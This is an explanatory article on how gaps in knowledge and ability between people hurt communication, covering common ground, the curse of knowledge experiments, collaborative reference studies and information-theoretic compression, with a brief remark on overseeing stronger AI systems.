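# How Capability Gaps Between Minds Degrade Explanation and Mutual Understanding

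## What has to go right for one mind to explain something to another

A capability gap is a difference between two parties in what they know, have practised or can work out on the task at hand. Such gaps exist between doctors and patients, teachers and pupils, and AI systems and the people who question them. The gap is usually why the two parties are talking, since nobody needs an explanation from someone who knows no more than they do, but it also makes the conversation harder. Psychologists have studied this difficulty mostly as a problem of communication, and philosophers as a problem of testimony (what a person may reasonably believe on another's word), while AI researchers now treat it as a problem of supervision.

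A visit to a garage shows where trouble can arise. A driver says that his car keeps cutting out. The mechanic asks whether it happens when the engine is hot, and he says he thinks so. She spends ten minutes under the bonnet and tells him, "It's the crank sensor. They go when they get hot." He nods and agrees to pay for a new one. (The sensor tracks the position of the engine's main shaft, and without its signal the engine's computer cannot time the spark.)

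The mechanic is the explainer here, the party that gives an explanation, and the driver is the recipient, the party that has to use it. Their exchange has four steps:

1. The recipient states the problem.
2. The explainer estimates what the recipient knows, and pitches the answer to suit.
3. The recipient takes up the answer.
4. The recipient judges whether the answer is right.

The gap in knowledge between the driver and the mechanic can make any of these steps fail. Suppose the stalling began the day after a friend fitted a new stereo. The driver does not mention it, because he has no idea that loose wiring behind a dashboard could stop an engine. The mechanic uses the words "crank sensor" several times a day and does not wonder whether the driver knows them. He may take "go" to mean "run" when she meant "fail". When he agrees to pay, he is judging by her manner and the look of the garage,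 because he could not tell a faulty sensor from a sound one. A later step can also succeed and hide an earlier failure, since the driver may perfectly understand an answer to the wrong question.

### Three kinds of gap

The driver and the mechanic happen to have different information. The driver, though the novice, knows about the stereo, and the mechanic does not. He could tell her in one sentence, if either of them knew it was worth mentioning.

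Minds also differ in trained expertise, which takes years to acquire. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) gives the example of meeting an ophthalmologist. He assumes that she knows the anatomy, diseases and treatment of the eye, so he knows what types of things she knows but few of the specifics. Her expertise will include jargon and ordinary words with special meanings, as "fruit" has among botanists. It may also include know-how that she would struggle to put into words.

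A gap in general ability is different from a gap in information or training. Two people read the rules of a board game together that neither has seen before, so they have the same information and no training in the game. One of them sees within minutes that whoever moves first can always win, but the other cannot follow the argument even when she explains it to him.

There is more evidence about gaps in information than about gaps in expertise, and least about gaps in general ability. Experimenters can create an information gap in a minute by telling one participant something and keeping it from another. To study expertise, they have to find trained people or train some. There are few studies of general ability, and they are hard to interpret because abler people usually know more as well. Theories of conversation help only a little. Clark argues that people work out what they share by sorting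 one another into communities, such as dentists or New Zealanders, and that personality traits are no use for this because they come in degrees. By the same argument, general ability would be no use either, since it also comes in degrees. Clark also supposes that people assume any adult they meet thinks as they do about many things. A large enough gap in ability would make that assumption less reliable, but findings about expertise gaps, such as those between mechanics and drivers, cannot establish by how much.

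### Stating the problem

Someone who asks for help has to describe something they do not know. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) draws on taped interviews with specialist librarians to distinguish four levels of need in this process. A person begins with a vague dissatisfaction, which Taylor called the visceral need. This becomes a conscious but rambling description in the person's head, then a formal statement. Finally, the person recasts it as a "compromised" question to suit what they think the library can deliver, and this is the only version the librarian receives.

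The question a person asks is often misleadingly precise. One inquirer asked a librarian for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* but was preparing a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another asked to confirm that a certain place existed but needed material on rat repellents. Librarians handled such questions by asking why the person wanted the information, since people who cannot define what they want can often say what they want it for. This works better when the explainer knows the subject. One librarian worked out what an engineer meant by "contact terminals" by suggesting one type after another, and credited his own practical experience in radio engineering. These accounts come from Taylor's interviews with skilled librarians, who were relying on memory, and he noted that nobody had figures on the process. The interviews therefore show how a question can mislead, but not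 how often this happens.

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, argued that a questioner needs knowledge both to frame a question and to interpret the reply. They had noticed that in a seminar on computer techniques for beginners, the beginners asked little and experienced programmers came to dominate the discussion. They proposed that the number of questions follows an inverted U. People far below the level of the material lack the framework to ask anything, people far above it have no gaps in their knowledge to fill, and those whose knowledge roughly matches it ask the most. If that is right, an explainer can learn little from silence, because a recipient with no questions may have followed everything or nothing.

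### Estimating what the other person knows

To pitch an answer well, the explainer has to judge her common ground with the recipient, which is what they both know and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of a woman who emails two men to say that she will be in town the next day. Her visit is common ground between the men if she addresses them both in one message, but if she writes to them separately, neither knows that the other knows.

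One formal definition stacks up levels: both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Clark's 2025 entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why nobody could carry this in their head. Four levels already come to 30 separate propositions for two people, and to more than 11,000 for ten. In his 1996 chapter Clark preferred a definition from the philosopher David Lewis, which starts from some shared basis *b*, such as a scene or an agreement. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group when:

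- everyone in the group is aware of *b*;
- *b* makes it plain to everyone that everyone is aware of *b*;
- *b* makes it plain to everyone that *p* is true.

If the driver and the mechanic are both looking at a lit warning light, it is common ground that the light is on, but not what it means, because only the mechanic can tell that from looking. An explainer can easily assume that because both people see the same thing, both understand it.

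Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, wrote that people infer common ground from the communities they both belong to, the scenes they have witnessed together, and what they have already said to each other. A mechanic with a new customer has very little of this to use. Her inferences may also be wrong without anyone noticing, since each person has only a private belief about what they share. Clark imagines a father who thinks a shell on the beach is a snail's while his son thinks it is a conch. Each assumes they agree, and they discover the mistake only when the father later mentions the snail shell and the son asks which one he means.

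Audience design is Clark and Murphy's term for fitting an utterance to its particular hearer. Hearers rely on speakers to do this. Suppose Anne points towards two men, one of them dressed as Napoleon, and says to Pierre, "Look at that man." Pierre reasons that she must expect him to know which man she means, so she must mean the one who stands out. His premise, which Clark and Murphy call the design assumption, is that the speaker has good reason to think the hearer can work out her meaning from their common ground. This assumption saves a lot of talk between equals but can do harm across a capability gap. The driver, for example, assumes that the mechanic chose words he would understand, so he settles on the nearest sense of "go" that he knows and does not ask.

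An explainer's estimates can be wrong in two ways, which psychologists measure separately. Calibration is how closely the estimates match the true level. Resolution is how well they rank the cases, even if they are all too high or too low. For example, two teachers, Ames and Bell, might each estimate what share of a class will correctly answer each of five questions.

| Question | True pass rate | Ames's estimate | Bell's estimate |
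|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 25% | 55% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| D | 55% | 85% | 55% |
| E | 65% | 95% | 40% |
| Mean | 39% | 69% | 39% |

*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) measures calibration as the average estimate minus the average true rate, and resolution as the correlation between estimates and true rates across the questions. Ames overestimates every pass rate by 30 points, so her calibration score is +30, where zero is ideal. Her resolution is a perfect 1 because her error is the same on every question. Bell's overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so his calibration score is zero, but his resolution is also about zero, which means he can barely tell which questions are hard.

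Ames will teach things in a sensible order but go too fast. She will skip question E because she thinks one pupil in twenty needs help with it, when about one in three does. Bell will allow roughly the right amount of time but divide it badly, hurrying past question A, which nine pupils in ten cannot answer. A colleague could correct Ames by telling her to subtract 30 from each of her estimates, but no such adjustment would correct Bell's. Tullis and Feder add that resolution probably depends on information from comparing items and calibration on information about the task as a whole, so learning a subject may not affect both equally. Their title refers to the curse of knowledge, the best-known error of this sort, in which people who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or will grasp.

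### Taking up the answer

A speaker who has guessed wrong can still find out if the hearer gives some sign. Grounding is the back-and-forth by which speakers establish that a hearer has understood. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides every contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the hearer gives evidence of having understood it. Both phases are necessary because the hearer may not notice the utterance, may notice it without catching the words, or may catch the words without grasping what the speaker meant. The driver who hears "crank sensor" clearly but has never come across the term is in the last position.

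According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than assuming it until someone objects. The evidence may be steady attention, a nod or an "uh-huh", or a next remark that fits. A fitting remark is more useful to an explainer than a nod, which the driver can give without understanding. If he asks whether a loose wire behind the stereo could have the same effect, he shows what he has understood and supplies the missing fact.

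A listener who lets the speaker continue signals that he has understood, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that this signal can be false. The listener may not have noticed his misunderstanding, or he may be pretending to understand. A capability gap plausibly makes both more likely. Noticing a misunderstanding requires some of the knowledge he lacks, and embarrassment about lacking it may lead him to pretend. Taylor observed that library users asked questions as though ashamed to show their ignorance.

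People aim for a mutual belief that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes, rather than for perfect understanding. Clark and Brennan call this standard the grounding criterion. A driver needs to understand less to approve a repair than to carry it out. But a novice may not know how much understanding his purpose requires, and so stop asking questions too early.

Speakers also try to limit the total effort that they and their listeners make. A mechanic who is unsure how much her customer knows can say "the crank sensor?" with a rising tone and let him ask for more, which is quicker than composing an explanation to suit everyone. This works only if the listener can reply. Broadcasters and newspaper reporters get no reply, as Clark observes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and a chemistry professor facing a mixed class has to decide whether to aim at the best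 prepared students or the worst.

A person can understand an answer without using it. Uptake is the share of the correct information offered that the recipient uses in a final decision. If the mechanic gives four sound pieces of advice and the driver acts on one, the driver's uptake is 25 per cent.

### Judging whether the answer is right

The mechanic and her listener can use grounding to reach a perfect understanding of what she meant, even if she is mistaken and the sensor works properly.

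The driver understands the answer if he can say what the sensor does and why heat matters. He can check it if he has some way of telling whether it is true. He has reason to trust its source if he has grounds for thinking the mechanic competent and honest. Any of these can occur without the others. He might follow every word but have no instrument to test the part. He might understand nothing and still check the result by driving for a month without a stall, although that is a better test of the repair than of the diagnosis, because the stalling may have stopped when the mechanic nudged the stereo's loose wire back into place while she worked. Or he might neither understand the answer nor check it, and trust the mechanic because the garage has been in business for thirty years.

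Much of what anyone believes rests on trust alone. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He notes that much of this evidence is accessible only to people with long specialised training, and that life is too short to collect it all. He concludes that deferring to experts can be more rational than insisting on checking everything, which would leave a person with cruder beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether a driver's good reason to think that a mechanic has good reasons for her diagnosis is itself evidence about the car. Either way, it is weaker than the mechanic's own evidence, and it doesn't help the driver decide which diagnosis to believe if a second garage blames the battery.

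*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a layperson should decide between rival specialists. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two options, which are to assess the issue or to assess the people. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the people, because a layperson facing a decision can't make up for the experts' training through effort alone. For example, a driver whose two garages disagree can ask which has the better record, or which profits more from its own diagnosis. But a record is useful only if somebody could tell which of the past answers were right, so this kind of trust depends on checks that other people have made.

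AI systems that outperform people make these questions practical. A person who consults one has to state the problem, understand the answer and judge it, much as the driver does, but with fewer of the usual cues. Chatbots have no life history or profession, as Clark notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so a nuclear physicist cannot tell at first whether to address one as a fellow physicist. Judging the answer is the hardest part for an overseer, the person or system that has to judge or correct an AI system's work. If the system is better at the task than any available expert, the overseer may have nobody else's checks to rely on. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system.

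## Song tappers, telephone experts and the curse of knowledge

Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford University, ran the best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge in 1990. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a familiar song on a table while a listener tried to name it. *Music Monday* (2019), a teacher's blog post about the experiment, reports that the songs came from a list of 25 and that the tappers predicted the listeners' chances before hearing their guesses. The tappers expected listeners to name half the songs. Listeners named three out of 120, or 2.5 per cent, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2021).

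A tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps, but the listener hears only knocks. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It comes from an unpublished dissertation that most writers know second-hand. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) cites it through a 1996 work by Ross and Ward and mentions no replication. The usual accounts also report no comparison with people who heard the taps without knowing the song and then estimated how many listeners would name it. Those people might have been too optimistic as well. Some tappers may also have had no idea and picked 50 per cent because it is the middle of the scale.

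The tapping game also illustrates the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can read their thoughts, feelings or intentions. Unlike the curse of knowledge, which is a mistake about what the other person knows, this illusion concerns what one's own words or gestures convey. The two often occur together. Tullis and Feder cite Keysar (1994), who found that people's own knowledge biased their predictions of whether others would take a message as sarcastic.

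Listeners make a similar mistake when they overestimate how well they have understood. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, native Italian speakers overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intent more for Spanish than for Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern, because the Chinese dialect is close to their own language. Partial understanding can therefore be more misleading than none. Neither person has a reason to check for a misunderstanding if the speaker thinks she has been clear and the listener thinks he has followed.

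### Measuring the pull of an answer

The term "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, adopted it at the suggestion of the decision researcher Robin Hogarth. They were questioning an assumption in economic models, that a person who knows more can always work out what a person who knows less will think, simply by ignoring the extra information. Probability theory expresses the ideal as the law of iterated expectations:

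E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

Here X is the quantity that both people want to forecast, I₀ is what the less informed person knows, and I₁ is all of that and more. The left side is the better-informed person's prediction of the other's forecast. The right side is the forecast itself. An ideal predictor would get it exactly right, but someone under the curse will give an answer that lies between that forecast and her own. Camerer and his co-authors measured how far it shifts with a weight, *w*:

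prediction = *w* × (informed forecast) + (1 − *w*) × (uninformed forecast)

Suppose people without inside information expect a company to earn $2.00 a share, and an insider knows it earned $3.00. If she predicts they will say $2.40, her *w* is 0.4. A *w* of zero would mean no curse, and a *w* of one would mean she thinks everyone knows what she knows. If the company had done worse than people expected, she would guess too low instead of too high.

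To test this, the economists first asked 51 students at the Wharton business school to forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. Other students, in two groups of nine, then traded certificates in a laboratory market. Each certificate paid a dividend equal to the 51 students' average forecast. The traders had the same reports and also the actual 1980 earnings, which they could have ignored because the dividend depended only on the forecasts.

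The actual figure affected the traders anyway. Market prices settled between the first group's forecasts and the actual earnings. One report, on the chemicals company Diamond Shamrock, included a remark that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A trader who knew this could easily think the remark gave the result away, but a reader who didn't might have passed over it.

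The economists also asked 32 MBA students at the University of Chicago to predict the forecasts without trading. Their predictions were biased towards the actual earnings too. Another 31 Chicago students, who did not know the actual earnings, showed no such bias, so knowing the earnings must have caused it. The tapping study did not include this comparison.

Trading cut the bias by about half, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The traders and the individuals also came from different universities, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the reduction. But the traders' own estimates also became less biased as they traded. Of the 131 estimates that moved clearly towards or away from the actual earnings, 83 moved away. Camerer and colleagues think that less biased traders helped correct the others by bidding and selling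 slightly more often.

The curse sometimes helps the less informed party. The seller of a faulty car may lower his price because the fault seems obvious to him, even though the buyer cannot see it. The curse is more harmful in hindsight bias, the same error applied to the past, in which people who know how something turned out exaggerate how predictable it was. Camerer and his co-authors therefore expect anyone who judges decisions by their results to blame people too much for bad luck.

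Loewenstein and colleagues found a larger effect with pictures. They showed 66 business students video clips that alternated between two images that were identical except for a detail such as a helicopter's shadow. The students estimated what share of their classmates would spot the difference unaided. The true figure was 20 per cent. Students who had not been given the answer guessed 30 per cent on average, and the same students guessed 58 per cent for a clip where they had been given it.

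### Experts on a new telephone

The students in these experiments had one extra fact. In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) tested whether years of practice have a similar effect. In her first study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would need to complete a complex task. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, the task was to learn basic operations on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. In her second study, Hinds manipulated expertise experimentally, which makes it less likely that some other difference between experts and novices explains the result.

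In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions because they underestimated how long novices would take. Popular accounts sometimes reverse the direction of this error. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021), a blog post that relays another blog's account, reports that experienced salespeople gave estimates about twice as long as the time beginners took. Hinds's own summary makes clear that the experts underestimated the time.

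Hinds suggests that people with intermediate experience may predict novices' performance best. A school or company that needs a beginner's manual might therefore do better to ask someone who learned the subject recently than to ask its leading expert, provided the expert checks the facts.

Her result may partly reflect experts' faulty memories of their own learning. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) proposes that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. An expert who remembers learning to use her phone in ten minutes, when it took her thirty, will expect a beginner to need ten. She would be correctly assuming that the beginner is like her earlier self but misremembering how long she took to learn.

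Experts can also misjudge their own ability to explain. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), a paper in *Cognitive Science* that shares its title with Hinds's, reports that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, but that they were surprised by the limits of their understanding once they tried. More educated people judged themselves accurately on some topics, but not on those related to the area they had studied most. The mechanic from the garage might know which part to replace but find, when she tries to explain, that she cannot say why heat makes it fail.

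### Overestimating everyone, or misjudging what is hard

Like the teacher Ames, an expert who overestimates beginners may still know which tasks they will find hardest. Tullis and Feder measured calibration and resolution separately in four experiments with 40 trivia questions. They knew how hard the questions were because 100 other students had already answered them, getting 44 per cent right on average.

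In the first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and then estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through all the questions three times, and their own scores rose from 43 to 88 per cent. The later experiments varied whether students saw the answers, how often they studied them, and whether they had to answer a question before estimating its difficulty for others.

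| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Effect on calibration | Effect on resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three rounds, with answers shown | Average overestimate rose from 9 to 12 points | Correlation with true difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49 |
| 2 | Answers shown for only half the questions | Worsened across rounds only where students saw answers | Fell across rounds with or without answers, but was higher overall with them |
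| 3 | Students estimated without answering first | No significant change across rounds | No significant change across rounds |
| 4 | Answers studied zero to three times; students answered before or after estimating | Worsened with study, and more so for students who answered first | About the same whether students answered before or after (0.48 and 0.47) |

The second experiment shows that knowledge can reduce one kind of accuracy while improving another. When students saw the answers, they overestimated their peers more but ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately than when they didn't. An answer can help a student judge how hard a question is. If a country's capital is a city she has never heard of, she can infer that few of her classmates will know it. By the third round the name is familiar, and she may have lost some of her initial surprise.

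The decline in ranking also occurred for questions whose answers students never saw, so learning cannot be its only cause. Tullis and Feder attribute it partly to noise, meaning that students based their estimates on the useful clues less consistently as they repeated the task.

### Why knowledge distorts the estimate

According to the anchoring account, people start from their own view and adjust for what the other person lacks, but stop adjusting too soon. This fits the share-price experiment, where predictions ended up between the two forecasts. Another account attributes the error to fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. A person who recalls an answer instantly may conclude that the question is easy, when she has just seen it often. Fluency would produce much the same predictions as anchoring, so the share-price experiment is not enough to tell which account is right.

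The trivia experiments come closer to testing these accounts. If either account explained why students got worse at ranking questions, students should have kept relying on their own performance after practice had made it a poor guide to other people's. Tullis and Feder used regressions to measure how strongly each student's correctness and speed predicted her estimates, and how strongly they predicted the questions' true difficulty. In the first experiment, students' reliance on their own performance fell by more than its usefulness did. In the fourth, estimating difficulty before answering also reduced that reliance but did not improve the ranking. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a lack of good clues about other people, rather than too much attention to oneself.

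Their fourth experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The weight students gave to their own performance fell from 0.55 to 0.48, but it should have been about 0.35. They still relied too much on their own performance, so a larger reduction might have helped. Tullis and Feder also accept that their results cannot separate anchoring from fluency as causes of the general overestimate, which is what people usually mean by the curse of knowledge.

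The picture experiment suggests that the curse of knowledge does not come only from being given an answer. Thirteen students found the difference themselves, so they knew it took some searching. On average they guessed that 63 per cent of their classmates would find it, slightly more than the students who had been given the answer. Those who failed to find it guessed 22 per cent, very close to the truth. The students who searched all seem to have used their own result to estimate everyone else's, as the anchoring account predicts. But the successful students may have found the difference quickly, in which case fluency could also explain their guesses.

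Another explanation, which applies only to experts, is that practice makes a skill automatic, so they stop noticing the separate steps and forget that a beginner has to learn each one. This cannot explain the curse in general, because the students in the market and picture experiments had practised nothing, but it might add to the error in people like Hinds's phone experts. However, according to OpenSesame's account of her study, the experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did. If that is right, they were still aware of the steps but misjudged how hard each one was to learn.

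### Attempts to correct the error

Trying harder does not seem to help much. According to OpenSesame, Hinds asked experts to think back to when they were learning and gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly meet, but neither method improved their predictions. If Roy and Christenfeld are right about memory, the first method was unlikely to work, because experts would remember learning as taking less time than it did. Tullis and Feder list other methods that failed, including warnings about the bias, instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective, and rewards and penalties in accounting decisions.

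The evidence on feedback is mixed. Camerer and his co-authors told 13 of their Chicago students the correct figure after each prediction, but these students did no better than the other 19. This may be because each figure was for a different company and so revealed little about the next one. The bias persisted even though all 32 students could earn money for accuracy, but the experiment had no unpaid group, so it cannot show whether payment reduced the bias.

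Another remedy is to ask someone who does not know the answer, but many people would rather ask someone who does. In a study by Loewenstein and his co-authors, 14 students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle, and 99 others predicted how long a solver would take. Predictors who knew the solution earned an average of $1.46 for their accuracy, and those who did not earned $1.77. Another 53 students could tie their own pay to either kind of predictor. They expected the informed predictors to earn more, and 33 of them chose one. Neither the difference in earnings nor the size of this majority was statistically significant by conventional standards. With the picture clips, most of the 66 students chose not to learn the answer before making their estimates, but 19 gave up a 50-cent bonus to learn it, and none of those 19 earned anything from their estimates.

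People can learn whose estimates to trust, which is easier than learning to correct their own. In a third experiment, 59 students repeatedly picked a past participant whose earnings they would share. Picking one who had known the answer cost 10 cents extra. From the third round onwards, the researchers revealed after each choice how many people had spotted the difference. The share of students who paid for a participant who had known the answer fell from 34 per cent in the fourth round to 19 per cent in the sixth.

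The trivia experiments suggest an easier precaution. When students did not have to answer a question before judging its difficulty for others, their estimates stayed about equally accurate from round to round. A teacher planning a lesson could likewise estimate how hard an exercise is before working through it. In conversation, the listener can also supply the missing clues by asking a question or looking puzzled.

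### How large the effect is

The error in Newton's study was more than 47 percentage points. In the first trivia experiment, when students doubled their own scores, their average overestimate grew by only three points. They had already seen each answer once before making their first estimate, so the full effect of knowing the answers may be larger, but it is still far from Newton's figure.

Ordinary optimism accounts for part of the apparent curse of knowledge. The students who tried the puzzle took 422 seconds on average, counting the full ten minutes for those who failed. Predictors who knew the solution guessed 216 seconds, 206 too few, while those who did not know it guessed 281 seconds, 141 too few. The uninformed group's error was therefore about two thirds as large as the informed group's. The payment rule may have exaggerated this share, because predictors earned nothing if their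 guess was too high.

Loewenstein and his co-authors also note that earlier research found the bias for insight problems, whose solutions look obvious once seen, but not for all other types of problem. They chose their own puzzles and pictures because the solutions were of this kind, and they warn against generalising from these materials.

Slightly overestimating what listeners know can spoil an explanation, because an explanation usually depends on their knowing several things at once. Suppose a lecture uses ten technical terms, and listeners must know all ten to follow it. The lecturer believes that 95 per cent of her audience know each term, but the true figure is 90 per cent. If knowing one term is independent of knowing the others, she will expect about 60 per cent of the audience to follow her, but only about 35 per cent will.

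## Experts and novices identifying New York landmarks together

The song tappers and telephone experts had to predict what other people knew without hearing from them. Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, instead had pairs of people talk to each other to arrange postcards of New York City landmarks in the same order. In some pairs both partners knew the city, in some neither did, and in others only one did.

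Partners judged each other's expertise almost at once and adjusted their wording to it. An expert talking to another expert can just say "the Chrysler Building". With a novice, she can describe the picture instead, or give both the name and a description, as in "the Chrysler Building, the one with the pointed silver top". The novice finds the card from the description and also hears the name, so the name alone may be enough next time. The novices in the study did learn names from the experts, which made their conversations more efficient.

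*What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reviews experiments on this combination of name and description. Speakers learned some invented names that their partners had not, and when they used one of those names, they almost always added a description. They used the combination more often when researchers told them that each item would appear only once, even though their partners would not need the name again. An expert may therefore teach a novice names without meaning to.

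A listener can also use a speaker's wording to judge what else the speaker knows. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus trained two people as experts on a role-playing game about invented creatures. Players always reached some levels before others, so anyone who used a name from a late level had probably learned the earlier names too. The experts estimated a partner's knowledge more accurately when they could use the partner's wording for the creatures. In a second experiment, people heard a partner use a name with a description and inferred which other names the partner probably knew.

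This may be how Isaacs and Clark's partners assessed each other so quickly. Someone who mentions the Flatiron Building by name probably knows the Chrysler Building as well. The inference is less reliable in subjects that people learn in no usual order. A self-taught programmer, for example, may know an obscure technique and lack a basic one.

### Settling on a description

The New York results fit a theory that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had published a year earlier, the collaborative model of reference. Earlier accounts mostly treated referring to something as the speaker's job alone. She chooses a phrase that picks out the object, and once she has said it she has finished. That may describe a writer addressing distant readers, but in conversation both people do the work, in a cycle:

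1. The speaker presents a description, or invites her partner to supply one.
2. The partner accepts it, rejects it or postpones judgment, perhaps with a doubtful "okay".
3. If the partner has not accepted the description, either person can correct it, add to it or replace it.
4. They judge the new version in the same way, and continue until both believe that the partner has understood well enough for their purpose.

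In one conversation that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs recorded, a speaker called an abstract figure "the rabbit". Her partner made a hesitant noise, so she added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and he accepted that. Another speaker described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left. His partner asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left, and he preferred her version and used it in the next round.

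A speaker could avoid these exchanges by starting with an unmistakable description, but she may not have time to compose one, or it may be too complex to take in at once. An expert who tries out a phrase on a novice, as the mechanic could with "the crank sensor?", does not need to guess correctly at first what the novice knows. Warnings and rewards did little to remove the curse of knowledge, but an expert who gets honest reactions can explain well despite it.

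### From 54 words to four

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs based the model partly on an experiment with eight pairs of Stanford students. Each student had the same 12 cards, which showed silhouettes made from the seven pieces of a tangram puzzle. A screen kept partners from seeing each other's cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

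Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. In the first round, only 18 per cent of placements followed the simplest pattern, in which the director describes the figure and the matcher accepts the description straight away. By the last round, 84 per cent did. Matchers asked for more description on 36 per cent of placements in the first round and 3 per cent in the last. The pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

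Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) follow one of these pairs on a single figure in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*. In the first round, the partners needed 54 words and six turns between them to establish that the figure resembled someone climbing stairs, with one foot far above the other and a diamond on the right. By the third round they needed 11 words, and by the sixth only four, including "stair climber".

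The matcher had fewer cards left to choose from as each round went on, but this only partly explains why descriptions got shorter. In the first round, it shortened them by 4.6 words for each position along the row. By the sixth, descriptions shortened by only 0.4 words per position, even though the number of cards fell in the same way in every round, because the partners were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on.

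Practice alone does not explain the change either. *Changing Ideas about Reference*, by Clark and Bangerter, describes an earlier experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer. Some speakers had a partner who replied, and others spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener. Speakers who got replies shortened their descriptions from an average of ten words to two. Clark and Bangerter report that the others did not shorten theirs, although Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say only that they shortened them less. Later studies found that descriptions composed without feedback were worse, and that listeners could not understand some of them.

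### Bringing in a newcomer

By the sixth round, a director has become a minor expert on the 12 silhouettes and has a private vocabulary for them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested what happens when the director then has to start again with someone else. In each group of three, the director did six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second. The second matcher spent the first six rounds in one of four places. There were 32 groups, eight for each place.

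| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Director's words per figure, last round with first matcher | Director's words per figure, first round with second matcher | Length of that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director and saw the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 seconds |
| Watched and listened by video from the next room | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 seconds |
| Listened in the same room but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 seconds |
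| Did something else in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 seconds |

Directors who met a complete newcomer went from about 8 words per figure to about 30. They evidently did not expect the newcomer to understand "stair climber", although a strong form of the curse of knowledge predicts that they would. But they had an advantage over most experts because they knew exactly where the newcomer had been, which a New Yorker talking to a stranger has to work out.

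The people who overheard everything without seeing anything did no better than those who had heard nothing, and their directors used more words. One possible reason is that they had attached the phrases to pictures they imagined and had to unlearn those associations. Novices who listen to experts without seeing what the experts are talking about may have much the same problem.

People who watched by video saw and heard the same things as those who sat beside the director, but the round that followed took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that a director cannot be confident that someone outside the conversation is paying attention and following. The video watchers also attended a different university from the rest, although first matchers at the two universities worked at similar speeds. The differences faded by the sixth round with the second matcher, when all four groups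 finished in 38 to 49 seconds.

### What mismatched expectations cost

Speakers can keep descriptions short because their listeners expect similar things. When their expectations differ, the speaker has to say more. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) used information theory to calculate how much more. They measured message length in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

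In their model the speaker wants to convey a message *m*. She gives it a probability *p*(*m*), and the listener gives it a probability *q*(*m*). These are their priors, meaning their expectations before she speaks. The two never differ by more than a factor of α:

*p*(*m*) / α ≤ *q*(*m*) ≤ α × *p*(*m*), for every message *m*

The two people also share a dictionary that lists every possible meaning of each expression. When the listener hears an expression, he picks the listed meaning he finds most likely. The speaker therefore looks for the shortest expression that will lead the listener to the right meaning, whatever his exact expectations are within the limit.

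Suppose α is 8, so the listener's probability for each meaning could be up to eight times higher or lower than the speaker's. She wants to refer to the Empire State Building and is considering the phrase "the tall building". She thinks there is a 32 per cent chance that someone in her position would mean the Empire State Building by it, and a 1 per cent chance that they would mean the Woolworth Building. The first is 32 times as likely, but the listener could still choose the second, because his figures could be 4 per cent for the Empire State Building and 8 per cent for the Woolworth Building. To be certain he will understand, she needs a phrase whose intended meaning is, by her own estimate, more than 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as any other.

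If α is written as 2 to the power Δ, the result is:

expected length ≤ *H*(*p*) + 2Δ + 2 bits

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the speaker's expectations, roughly the average message length needed if both people had identical expectations. The bound includes 2Δ because the speaker has to allow for the factor of α twice, once for the intended meaning and once for competing meanings. Haramaty and Sudan (2012), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, restate the bound as *H* + 2Δ plus a constant.

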